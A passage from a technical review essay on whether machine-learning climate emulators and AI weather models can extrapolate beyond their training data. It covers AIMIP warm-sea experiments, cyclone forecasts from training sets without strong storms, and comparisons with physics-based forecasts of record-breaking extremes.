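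The historical training set has 20 years of data and the combined set has 40, so some of the improvement could come from having twice as many examples, especially for rare extremes. A control trained on 40 historical years would show how much of it comes from seeing the warmer climate.

Temperature shows more simply where extrapolation begins to fail. In *Can ML-based statistical downscaling models reliably extrapolate into the future?*, Ivanov, Fuentes Franco and Koenigk (2026) trained a deterministic U-Net on a reconstruction of past European weather. The U-Net matched a regional climate model well for the historical period and a low-emissions future. Under high emissions, the warming it predicted began to diverge modestly from the regional model's once the region was about 2 °C warmer than in the training data.

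The divergence was largest in summer, while winter trends stayed close to the regional model. This fits the idea that individual days matter, because warm winter days have precedents in other seasons but the hottest summer days may have none. Adding some future data to the training set brought the long-term trends back into line with the regional model. Smoothing is a minor problem for temperature, so these results are fairly clear evidence that the unseen climate made the predictions less accurate.

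For extreme rain, however, training on future data is not always enough. All the models in the 2025 New Zealand comparison had trained on nearly the whole century, and most still underestimated the change. The group at ETH Zurich tried building an assumption into the model instead. For historical training in *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, one version of their EnScale model first fits a linear model, then removes the trend from the inputs and uses a neural network to predict what the linear model missed. The linear part can then continue the warming trend while the network's inputs stay within the range it was trained on. This works only if the remaining variation behaves the same way in a warmer climate.

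### An experiment that would separate the causes

*CORDEX-ML-Bench* already contains most of the parts needed for this test. Some of its deterministic models serve as the first stage of a generative model. The New Zealand group's U-Net supplies the smooth map for its GAN, and the French group's ParamUNET does something similar for a diffusion model. For each pair, researchers could compare how much of the increase in extreme rain each model loses when the training data contain no future climate. The training sets with and without future climate should cover the same number of years, and the results should be given in both millimetres and per cent.

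The deterministic model should also get any help with heavy rain that the GAN gets, such as an intensity constraint. As a second, simpler control, researchers could multiply the historically trained deterministic model's heavy rain by a fixed factor, chosen so that its extremes match those in held-back historical data. If this rescaled model captured as much of the future increase as the historically trained GAN, the GAN would only be smoothing less.

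Swapping the two stages between models trained on history and on the future would show which stage causes the GAN's 20-point loss. One version would combine the smooth map from a future-trained network with a history-trained residual generator, and another would do the reverse. If the first version recovered most of the loss, the problem would lie in the deterministic stage, and better generative training would do little to fix it.

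The test would also need many simulated years. In Rampal and colleagues' large set of GAN projections, the change in Christchurch's one-in-ten-year rainfall extreme ranged from −30% to +150% across simulations. Giving both emulators the same large-scale weather removes much of this noise from the comparison, but the local part of the noise remains.

Finally, researchers should separately score days that are warmer or moister than any in the historical training data. On other days, the GAN could do better just by interpolating with less smoothing. If the historically trained GAN still reproduced the percentage increase on those unprecedented days better than the rescaled deterministic model, that would be good evidence that it extrapolates.

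## Climate emulators asked to simulate a warmer world

A climate emulator has to produce the atmosphere itself, usually by feeding each output back in as the next input, whereas a downscaling emulator takes its large-scale weather from a climate model that already includes the effects of warming. *AIMIP Phase 1* asked six groups to run eight climate emulators with seas 2 °C and 4 °C warmer than observed. The results differed widely, and several emulators predicted that the land would cool. As a group, the generative models did no better than the deterministic ones.

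### How the test works

The groups trained their emulators on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model. The rules limited training to the years 1979–2014. Each group ran five simulations covering late 1978 to the end of 2024. In each one, the emulator receives the observed monthly sea surface temperatures, the sea ice and the seasonal cycle of sunlight, and simulates the atmosphere. The years 2015–2024 test mild extrapolation, because they were warmer than most of the training period.

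For the warm-world runs, the groups added 2 °C or 4 °C to the sea surface everywhere and left the sea ice unchanged. This is far outside the training range overall, although some local temperatures remain within it. A patch of the North Atlantic that warms from 10 °C to 14 °C reaches a temperature that is common elsewhere in the data. A tropical sea that warms from 30 °C to 34 °C has almost no precedent, and no training year had all the seas 4 °C warmer at once.

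The organisers withheld carbon dioxide because it rose steadily throughout the training period, so an emulator could use it to identify the date. It might learn, for example, that a certain concentration means late 1997 and therefore a strong El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. This association would fit the training record well but would be useless in any other climate.

An emulator that isn't given carbon dioxide levels has to infer the warming of the land from sea temperatures, which is possible in principle. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) point out that physics-based models reproduce the historical warming when they receive the observed sea temperatures, even with carbon dioxide held at pre-industrial levels. Warmer seas send warmer, moister air inland, and that air also radiates more heat down to the ground.

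The warm runs can't be checked against an exact truth because no such planet exists, so the organisers used a physics-based model, CM4, as a guide, and only for the 4 °C case. In physics-based models, the air over the sea warms about as much as the water, and the air over land warms more. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (Singh, Brunstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an average global response of 4.48 °C. If the air over the sea, which covers about 70% of the planet, warmed by exactly 4 °C, the air over land would have to warm by about 5.6 °C to give that average. Physics-based models also disagree with each other, so a small gap between an emulator and CM4 isn't necessarily an error, but cooling over land almost certainly is.

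### What happened over land

The table sorts the emulators by how the air near the ground responded. It treats the two versions of NeuralGCM as one because they share a simulated atmosphere and differ only in the resolution of their output.

| Emulator | Type | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Generative, part physics | Sea air warms as expected, land warms more |
| DLESyM | Deterministic | Sea air warms as expected, land warms more |
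| ArchesWeather | Deterministic | Warming without the extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Generative (flow matching) | Warming without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Deterministic | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| cBottle | Generative (diffusion) | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Generative (diffusion) | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

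Each of the three outcomes occurred in at least one deterministic and at least one generative emulator. This comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from generative training, because it covers so few models, all built differently. But any benefit was too small to distinguish from the effects of the other differences between the models.

The cooling is a different failure from the ones described so far. An emulator that reverted to its training average would show no warming over land, and one that extended its last trend would show some. Cooling looks more like an arbitrary continuation, which can be expected when many functions fit the same data. Yermakov and colleagues note that the long-term trend in sea temperature is small compared with its seasonal and year-to-year swings, so the record contains little information about how land responds when all the seas warm together. It contains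 much more about the response to El Niño, which recurred several times in the training years, and most of the emulators reproduced that response well.

Rainfall varied between emulators about as much as temperature did, although in most of them, as in CM4, rain increased where the tropical winds converge. (ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen don't predict rain.) An emulator can have a good rainfall response even if other parts of its simulation are wrong. An earlier comparison, *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (2025), tested ACE, NeuralGCM and cBottle with the same kind of uniform warming. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* reports that, in that comparison, ACE warmed too little at every height in the atmosphere but had a surprisingly realistic rainfall response.

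Some of the differences may come from how the groups handled land in the maps of sea temperature, which have no values there. Four of the six groups filled the gaps. The cBottle group used a constant 290 K, or about 17 °C, and left it unchanged in the warm runs, so the network received warm seas next to unwarmed "land". The DLESyM group interpolated between neighbouring seas and then warmed the filled values as well. Its network also receives a map of land and sea, which helps it learn to ignore those values but doesn't guarantee that it will, so part of DLESyM's realistic land warming could come directly from its inputs.

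The organisers acknowledge that filling can't be the whole explanation. ArchesWeather also used fixed values over land but still warmed there. ACE merges sea temperatures with its own land temperatures, so it needed no filling, yet it cooled.

### A deterministic emulator and its generative twin

ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen come close to a controlled comparison. ArchesWeather averages the predictions of four networks, each trained to minimize squared error. They predict the next day's atmosphere from the atmosphere of the previous two days, along with sea temperatures and sea ice. ArchesWeatherGen starts from this average and uses a flow matching network to add a random correction, following the same two-stage design as the GAN for New Zealand rainfall.

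In the present climate, the correction improved the simulation of extremes, as generative training should. Singh and colleagues found that the two emulators had similar errors in their average climate, but ArchesWeather clearly missed the highest humidities, while ArchesWeatherGen followed ERA5 closely. ArchesWeatherGen was also better at rare strong winds. For air pressure, which varies smoothly, it seemed to add too much variability, and its distribution for 2015–2024 was slightly worse than ArchesWeather's.

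With warmer seas, the generative correction did not produce the missing extra warming over land. It did seem to help with moisture. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. At a height of about three kilometres near the equator, humidity rose by 6.1% per degree in ArchesWeatherGen, close to that rate, and by less in ArchesWeather. But two physics-based models, CESM2 and CM4, gave much larger increases than either emulator.

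It is unclear whether this improvement in simulated humidity comes from extrapolation. Smoothing a single forecast doesn't change the long-term average, but these emulators reuse their output as input about 16,500 times during a run. If ArchesWeather's humidity maps are too smooth every day, its average humidity may drift too. ArchesWeatherGen could then respond better to warming just because it smooths less.

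The twins are almost identical on another measure. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each emulator's five runs differed in monthly moisture. As a rough guide, if fluctuations in moisture grow by 7% per degree, 2 °C of warming raises their size by 14% and their variance by 31%. The variance rose by 16% in ArchesWeather and 17% in ArchesWeatherGen, about half the expected 31%. It rose by 37% in NeuralGCM and doubled in ACE, whose runs drifted apart in the unfamiliar climate.

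### Why the twins warm too little

Singh and colleagues suspect that the cause is regression to the mean. ArchesWeather predicts the next day's atmosphere directly, and on unfamiliar inputs its prediction may be biased towards the training average. Even a slight bias would matter because it would recur on every simulated day.

Suppose the air over some region is *x* degrees warmer than normal, and the seas are 4 °C warmer. Each day the air should close a tenth of the gap between them:

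*x*_new = 0.9*x* + 0.1 × 4.

Repeating this for long enough gives the correct warming of 4 °C. If the network shrinks each daily prediction by 2% towards the training average, which is zero on this scale, the air instead settles where *x* = 0.98(0.9*x* + 0.4), at about 3.3 °C, or 17% less warming.

If the network predicted the daily change instead, the same 2% error would apply to 0.1(4 − *x*). The air would warm slightly more slowly but still reach 4 °C. Singh and colleagues suggest this remedy for the same reason. But in their earlier experiments, emulators that predicted changes became unstable over long runs.

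The researchers had expected regression to the mean to dominate, and were surprised by how well the emulators responded. Their results don't settle how the error grows with distance from the training range, because two of their findings are hard to reconcile. They describe the global warming in ArchesWeatherGen as proportional to the warming of the seas, which fits a constant daily lean like the one in the example. But they also report that, latitude by latitude, the response to 4 °C was close to the response to 2 °C, which would mean the emulator was levelling off.

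### cBottle and NeuralGCM

cBottle is the purest generative model in the comparison. It doesn't step forward in time. For each moment it draws a new snapshot of the whole atmosphere from a diffusion model, given the sea temperatures and a few other inputs. No error can build up from one day to the next, so the daily lean in the example can't explain why it warmed too little over the sea and cooled over land. What it learned about the link between sea and land must have been wrong for warmer seas.

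Drawing each snapshot independently also made the emulator's climate too steady from month to month. Real weather persists, so a month can be warm throughout. With independent snapshots, warm and cold days cancel out, and monthly averages vary little. The cBottle group partly corrected this by correlating the random numbers used to generate successive snapshots, but the correlation halved every 24 hours.

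The two diffusion models still produced too little variety. In Landsberg and colleagues' figures, monthly land temperatures typically varied between runs of the same emulator by about 1.1 °C in cBottle and 0.8 °C in MD-1.5, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 °C in the other emulators and 1.7 °C in a set of physics-based models. Drawing from a learned distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic spread, which depends on the distribution the model learns. A distribution of single snapshots leaves out how weather persists.

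NeuralGCM gave one of the two most realistic temperature responses. It calculates the large-scale motion of the air from physical equations and uses a network for other processes, such as the effects of clouds. It is also generative, since it receives random numbers and trains on the CRPS. The physical core is the more obvious reason for its success, because the equations of motion still hold in a warmer climate. But DLESyM did about as well on temperature without a physical core, and it trained on a squared-error loss, so neither physics nor generative training was necessary for a realistic land response in this test.

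### The same weakness in the present climate

The organisers warned in advance that large errors were likely in the warm runs unless something in an emulator's design prevented them. They added, though many of them had also built the emulators, that these runs may be a poor guide to how useful the emulators are in or near the present climate. This is a reasonable point, because someone who needs thousands of possible versions of last winter does not need an emulator that can simulate a world 4 °C warmer.

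The decade from 2015 to 2024 provides a check on this defence. The next table uses Landsberg and colleagues' figures for the average error in land temperature. A negative shift means the emulator became too cold relative to ERA5 as the climate moved away from the training years.

| Emulator | Error in 1979–2014 (°C) | Error in 2015–2024 (°C) | Shift (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
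| DLESyM | −0.19 | −0.40 | −0.21 |
| ArchesWeather | +0.14 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | +0.16 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| MD-1.5 | −0.47 | −1.15 | −0.68 |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | +0.09 | −0.60 | −0.69 |
| cBottle | +0.09 | −0.65 | −0.74 |

All seven emulators shifted towards cold, and the three that shifted by far the most are the same three that cooled the land in the warm runs. The warm runs seem to have exaggerated an existing weakness. Seven emulators is a small sample, and DLESyM had an advantage because its training data ran to the middle of 2016. Still, the pattern suggests that the warm runs are informative about the near future, at least for average temperature.

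ArchesWeatherGen shifted slightly more than its deterministic counterpart. The difference is small and comes from only one trained version of each model, so it may mean nothing, but it does not support the idea that sampling helps a model handle a changing average.

*Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) had already found this kind of lag in an earlier version of ACE and in two AI weather models. When the models simulated recent northern winters, their average land temperatures resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. An emulator with this fault could still produce realistic storms and seasons, so a user would notice the problem only by comparing its long-term averages with data from after the training period.

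### Correlations that stop holding

Gavin Schmidt, the climate scientist who wrote the RealClimate post on training with random ocean patterns, concludes from AIMIP that the emulators don't learn physics and then apply it: "they are learning correlations which they assume persist." His main example, the persistence of weather from day to day, can't explain cBottle's results because cBottle isn't given the previous day's weather, but his broader diagnosis fits it well.

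It also fits ACE, whose developers have traced one such correlation. Earlier versions received carbon dioxide as an input, and they reproduced the historical warming. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* reports that when one of them received the observed warming of the seas but a carbon dioxide concentration fixed at its 1979 level, its global air temperature rose by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020. In the physics-based model that it imitates, the air kept warming with the seas. The emulator had learned to link the warming trend to carbon dioxide instead of sea surface temperature, and the trend largely disappeared when AIMIP removed carbon dioxide from the inputs.

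Yermakov and colleagues tried to make ACE rely more on the sea by making two changes to a generative version, which had also missed much of the recent warming.

One was masking. At each training step they hid up to 20 of the 43 inputs, chosen at random, and still required the network to predict every output. A network trained this way can't depend too heavily on any single input, because that input may be missing.

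The other change was to subtract the planet's average surface temperature from all the temperature maps. The network predicts how each place differs from the average, which is added back at the end. Much like the use of relative humidity, this builds in an assumption, in this case that a warmer world has the familiar temperature pattern around a higher average. If all the seas warmed by 4 °C, the average would rise by nearly 3 °C even before the land responded.

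The next table shows errors in air temperature near the ground for 2015–2024. A negative trend error means too little warming. The fine-grid figures come from one trained network per row, and the coarse-grid figures are averages over five networks.

| Version of ACE | Typical error, fine grid (°C) | Trend error, fine grid (°C per decade) | Typical error, coarse grid (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.51 |
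| Masking only | 0.51 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| Average removed only | 0.40 | −0.28 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.17 |

On the fine grid, each change alone made the typical error worse, and the two together improved it only from 0.30 to 0.27. Yermakov and colleagues emphasise a larger drop, from 0.40 to 0.27, but that comparison starts from a network that already had the average removed. Each row reports a single network, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The coarse-grid results are more convincing, and most of the improvement there came from removing the average rather than masking.

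Even the best version missed part of the warming. The two changes also raised the emulator's error in total atmospheric water from 0.47 to 0.73 kg per square metre. This is a serious drawback for studying heavy rain, which depends on that water.

### Training data that include the answer

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* describes the more successful repair of ACE, which added simulations to the training data in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. These were nine five-year runs of a physics-based model, all with seas that warmed by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days, the researchers reset carbon dioxide to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value, so its level did not indicate how warm the seas were.

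With these data in its training set, ACE reproduced the physics-based model's response to seas 4 °C warmer with a typical error of only 0.22 °C across the map. It captured the extra warming over land and closely matched the changes in extreme daily rainfall. The researchers trained versions with and without the rule that conserves energy, and the rule made no consistent difference in this test, so most of the improvement came from the new data.

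Changing ACE's training data improved it more than making it generative did. The repaired ACE is generative, while the earlier versions that failed were deterministic. To separate the causes, the researchers trained the same generative model on the same number of simulated years but without the random carbon dioxide runs. This model did somewhat better than the old deterministic version, perhaps partly because it was also trained on a wider mix of climates, but it was still far less accurate than the version trained with those runs.

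The new training runs warm the seas uniformly by up to 5 °C, so a test at 4 °C falls inside the training range and this success is not extrapolation in the strict sense. The method works by training ACE on simulations of a warmer climate, as was done for the rainfall emulators, so ACE inherits any errors the physics-based model makes about that climate. The AIMIP emulators learned from a record tied to real observations, which contains no such runs.

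An emulator also needs to be trained on climates that are out of balance. An earlier version of ACE had trained only on climates that had fully adjusted to their carbon dioxide. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled in a simulation, most of ACE's atmosphere jumped almost at once to the final, warm state, although the ocean beneath it was still cool. Rainfall dropped by nearly 1 mm a day, roughly ten times as much as in physics-based models.

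Most of that drop came from a built-in physical rule that makes the emulator balance its water budget at every step. The emulator had suddenly predicted much more vapour in the air without enough extra evaporation to supply it, so the rule balanced the budget by cutting rainfall to an incorrect amount.

### A milder test in the ocean

Another approach starts with a climate that differs from the training data but isn't much warmer. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) does this with an ocean emulator and simulations of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. Earth's orbit was slightly different then, which changed how sunlight was spread across seasons and latitudes. Wind and weather patterns shifted, but average ocean temperature and saltiness changed only modestly.

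The emulators captured the ocean's average response below the surface and reproduced measures of its variability in the new climate. This is encouraging because an emulator that had only memorised its training climate would have missed the response. But the researchers chose the mid-Holocene because it stays within the range of the training data, and they warn that future warming could bring much larger shifts in temperature and saltiness. The experiment therefore tested the emulators on new patterns of familiar values, which were also the easier case for drawings, videos and additive models.

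Schmidt doubts that present emulators could pass a harder test from the past, such as simulating the last ice age. Researchers could check the results of such a test against partial records of the climate in ice cores, sediments and fossils. Adding 4 °C to every sea lacks this advantage, because the results have to be compared with those of another model.

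## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Unlike simulations of a warmer world, weather forecasts can be checked against real weather within days. AI models now forecast ordinary weather about as well as the best physics-based systems, or better. Two studies, from 2025 and April 2026, found that they fall short on the strongest storms and on record heat, cold and wind. Replies from October 2026 argue that the study of records compared forecasts of different kinds, and report that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than a leading physics-based ensemble.

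The replies defend AI forecasts well, but they provide much less evidence about extrapolation, because a record at one place often resembles weather from elsewhere in a model's global training data.

### Forecasting strong cyclones after training on weak ones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet, a deterministic AI weather model, on data without strong tropical cyclones. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so the researchers removed from the 1979–2015 ERA5 data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This roughly removes storms of Category 3 and above.

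The cut removed a quarter of the data, so a control version omitted the same amount at random but kept every strong storm. Another version used all the data. The researchers trained each version five times from different starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

The full and control versions forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though their forecast storms were somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms, but its forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after the storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, the model weakened the storm towards pressures in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they were becoming numerically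 unstable.

This is unusually clean evidence of a failure to extrapolate. All the versions share the same design and training loss, so smoothing can't explain the difference between them. The predictions levelled off just beyond the edge of the training range instead of returning to an average or continuing a trend.

Two further versions were trained with strong storms removed from only one ocean, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both did much better on storms in that ocean than the version trained without strong storms anywhere, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms there did about as well as the version trained on all the data. FourCastNet evidently applied what it learned from storms in one ocean to storms in another.

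However, low pressure alone was not enough, and it helped to train on storms that work in the same way as the ones being forecast. Even the version trained without strong tropical cyclones had many storms below 988 hPa from outside the tropics in its training data. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on the heat that condensing water vapour releases.

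### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) covered far more events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 for 1979–2017 as the records. They then counted the cases in 2020 that broke these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands of cases.

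One study compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather conditions, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest in the first few days of the forecast.

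The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. The same pattern appeared in 2018. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The researchers expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble, since those models learn from the same historical data.

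### Why an average can look like a cap

Wessel and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to the same averaging that reduced the predicted heat in the earlier London example. HRES avoids this averaging because it simulates one possible course of the weather.

Some evidence for this comes from *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), which revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. GraphCast forecast 3,888 cases of record heat two days ahead but only 1,966 ten days ahead, while the count for HRES fell only from 5,489 to 4,874. FuXi's cases of record wind fell from 1,096 to 38 over the same lead times. Uncertainty grows with lead time, which pulls an average towards ordinary weather, whereas a cap set by the training data should not drop as the forecast gets longer. Pangu-Weather's counts changed much less, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

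Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that averaging can also produce an underestimate that grows with the margin by which an event breaks the record. Suppose that on certain days the temperature is equally likely to be anything from 37 to 43 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 40 °C, even if nothing caps the forecast. Days that break the record average 41.5 °C, so the forecast is on average 1.5 °C too low for them. It is on average 2 °C too low for days that break the record by more than 1 °C, and 2.5 °C too low for days that break it by more than 2 °C.

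But this argument doesn't explain why HRES did better. A perfect physics run in this example would be a random draw between 37 and 43 °C. The draw would be unrelated to which days turn out hottest, so on record days its forecasts would also average 40 °C, the same 1.5 °C too low. Its mean squared error on those days would be 6, against 3 for the constant forecast of 40 °C. Avoiding averaging therefore doesn't by itself reduce the error on record days.

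HRES must have had some other advantage. It might have had better information about those days, it might tend to forecast temperatures that are too high, or the data used as truth might have favoured it. Wessel and colleagues found that for records set in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases. An ordinary ensemble member would be warmer than that average only about half the time.

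### Two versions of the truth

Researchers usually check AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against the operational analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere at the moment a forecast starts. Zhang and colleagues did the same in their main comparison. The analysis comes from a newer, higher-resolution version of ECMWF's model than ERA5 does.

Van Velthoven and colleagues checked every model against both. The table shows typical errors in two-day forecasts of the same 2020 records, which they identified with ERA5.

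| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against operational analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For the same forecasts of the same record heat events, HRES is far more accurate than the AI models when scored against its own analysis, but far less accurate when scored against ERA5. For record wind, HRES has the smallest error against both references, so the AI models' weakness there is harder to attribute to the reference data.

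One of Zhang and colleagues' checks is also less open to this criticism than the others. They compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast, using the operational analysis as truth for both, and HRES still performed better. That version of GraphCast had received extra training on the operational analysis for 2016–2021, which should have helped it because those years include the test year, 2020.

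### Scoring only the days when a record fell

Another problem with the evidence against AI models is that measuring errors only on record days leaves out false alarms. Suppose the record is 40 °C and ten mornings look identical to the forecaster. Nine of those days reach 36 °C and one reaches 41 °C.

| Forecast for every day | Squared error on the record day | Average squared error over all ten days |
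|---|---|---|
| 36.5 °C, the average | 20.25 | 2.25 |
| 41 °C | 0 | 22.5 |

Comparing forecasts only on days when a record was broken would favour one that often predicts records, even if nine in ten of those predictions were false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on cases where both forecasts exceeded the record, whether or not it was then broken. HRES still did better. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check for heat, which model did better again depended on the reference data.

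Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares HRES with three deterministic AI models on records in 2022. HRES tended to do best when the score covered only observed records, while the AI models generally did better on scores that cover all days but give weight to extremes. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms.

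The weighted scores can be biased too. Suppose again that the record is 40 °C. One of these scores, a version of squared error, gives a penalty of 4 points for forecasting 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C, and 12 points for forecasting 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C. This favours cautious forecasts, which models trained on squared error tend to give.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such advantages by recalibrating every model in the same way. Their method uses the outcomes that followed similar forecasts to turn each single forecast into a probability distribution. It requires only that a higher forecast lead to a distribution shifted toward higher values. After this step, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings, including at record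 thresholds.

The AI models therefore seem to rank days well even when they underestimate the peaks. But the recalibration used the same outcomes it was scored on, including the records. It shows how much information the forecasts contained, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used them to predict the size of an unprecedented event.

### AI ensembles against a physics-based ensemble

Comparing ensembles avoids much of this trouble because the neural and physics-based models then produce the same kind of forecast. Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. They tested two neural models against ECMWF's 50-run physics-based ensemble: WeatherNext 2, which is trained on the CRPS, and WeatherGen, the operational version of the diffusion model GenCast.

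They also included the same physics-based ensemble after a simple statistical correction, which adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread in each grid cell based on how past forecasts turned out. Weather services commonly make such corrections before issuing a forecast.

The next table treats the operational analysis as the truth. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. It covers all cases, so false alarms count against a model.

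| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The miss rates in the first column of figures come only from cases where a record occurred, so predicting too many records also lowers them. The corrected ensemble has the lowest miss rate partly because it predicts almost 40% too many records. Its improvement over the raw ensemble also suggests that most of the raw ensemble's misses came from a cold bias and too little spread, which a few adjustable parameters can correct.

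The Brier scores are better evidence, and both AI ensembles also beat the corrected physics-based ensemble on them. The AI ensembles' forecast probabilities closely matched how often records occurred. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to values near it.

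The ranking also depends on the reference data used for scoring. Both AI models had been trained on the operational analysis. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as truth instead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, but not three and a half days ahead. In forecasts for 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, was clearly the best when scored against ERA5 and the worst when scored against the operational analysis.

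Weather station readings are a more neutral test, although they also feed into both datasets. On this test, the AI models still have an advantage, but a smaller one than the first comparison suggests. At 5,778 stations, 50–52% of records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI models' Brier scores for records were 7–10% better three days ahead and 16–19% better three and a half days ahead.

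### Far beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. Because breaking a record by a tenth of a degree isn't much of a test, they used thresholds beyond the record as well as the record itself. They set these thresholds in standard deviations of the monthly extremes at each place. For example, if a city's July record is 40 °C and its July maxima have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 43 °C.

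The forecasts were scored with a form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that focuses on extremes. For heat, it replaces every forecast or observed value below a threshold with the threshold, then calculates the CRPS as usual. For two-day forecasts scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% with the threshold at the heat record, and by 55–62% with the threshold two standard deviations above it.

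The AI ensembles' growing lead is weak evidence of extrapolation because it comes mainly from days when temperatures stayed below the threshold. The physics-based ensemble gave heat above the higher threshold more than eight times the probability that the heat's actual frequency justified, and the AI ensembles scored better by avoiding those false alarms. Only 28 cases of such heat occurred, many perhaps from the same few events, and three of the four AI ensembles scored worse on them than the physics-based one.

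Those 28 cases don't prove that the AI models failed either, since an ensemble that predicts extreme heat too often has an advantage when only those cases are scored. The physics-based ensemble's excess of extreme heat predictions may also be partly artificial, because the thresholds come from ERA5, whose typical temperatures differ somewhat from those of the newer ECMWF model.

The evidence for the AI models is stronger for record cold. There were 203 cases two standard deviations beyond the record, and all four AI ensembles did better on them than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 averaged a score of 0.38 °C on these cases, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble. It scored slightly worse on the other days, but its overall score was still 41.5% better.

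Wind was the hardest variable. At the longest lead times, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast lost their advantage over the physics-based ensemble for wind speeds well beyond the record, and the small GenCast did worse than the ensemble at every threshold. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout. Good results for temperature therefore don't guarantee good results for other variables.

### Whether a local record is new to the model

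All these studies define a record separately for each place and calendar month. A record March temperature in Paris may be ordinary there in June, and a record July temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid. Networks like these train on data from the whole globe and all seasons. Sun and colleagues point out that AI weather models often scale each variable by its global mean and spread, so an event that is extreme for its location may be unremarkable as an input.

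Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of April 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions during its training period. Researchers call this kind of transfer between regions translocation, as opposed to extrapolation. The cyclone experiment showed it under controlled conditions, where FourCastNet could forecast Category 5 storms in one ocean after training on them only in others, but failed when its training data contained none.

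Translocation also makes it less plausible that a network caps its forecasts at the local record. The network would have to learn that a temperature that appears often elsewhere in its training data can't occur at this location. It could learn this, since its inputs identify the location, but averaging is a simpler explanation for much of the underestimate.

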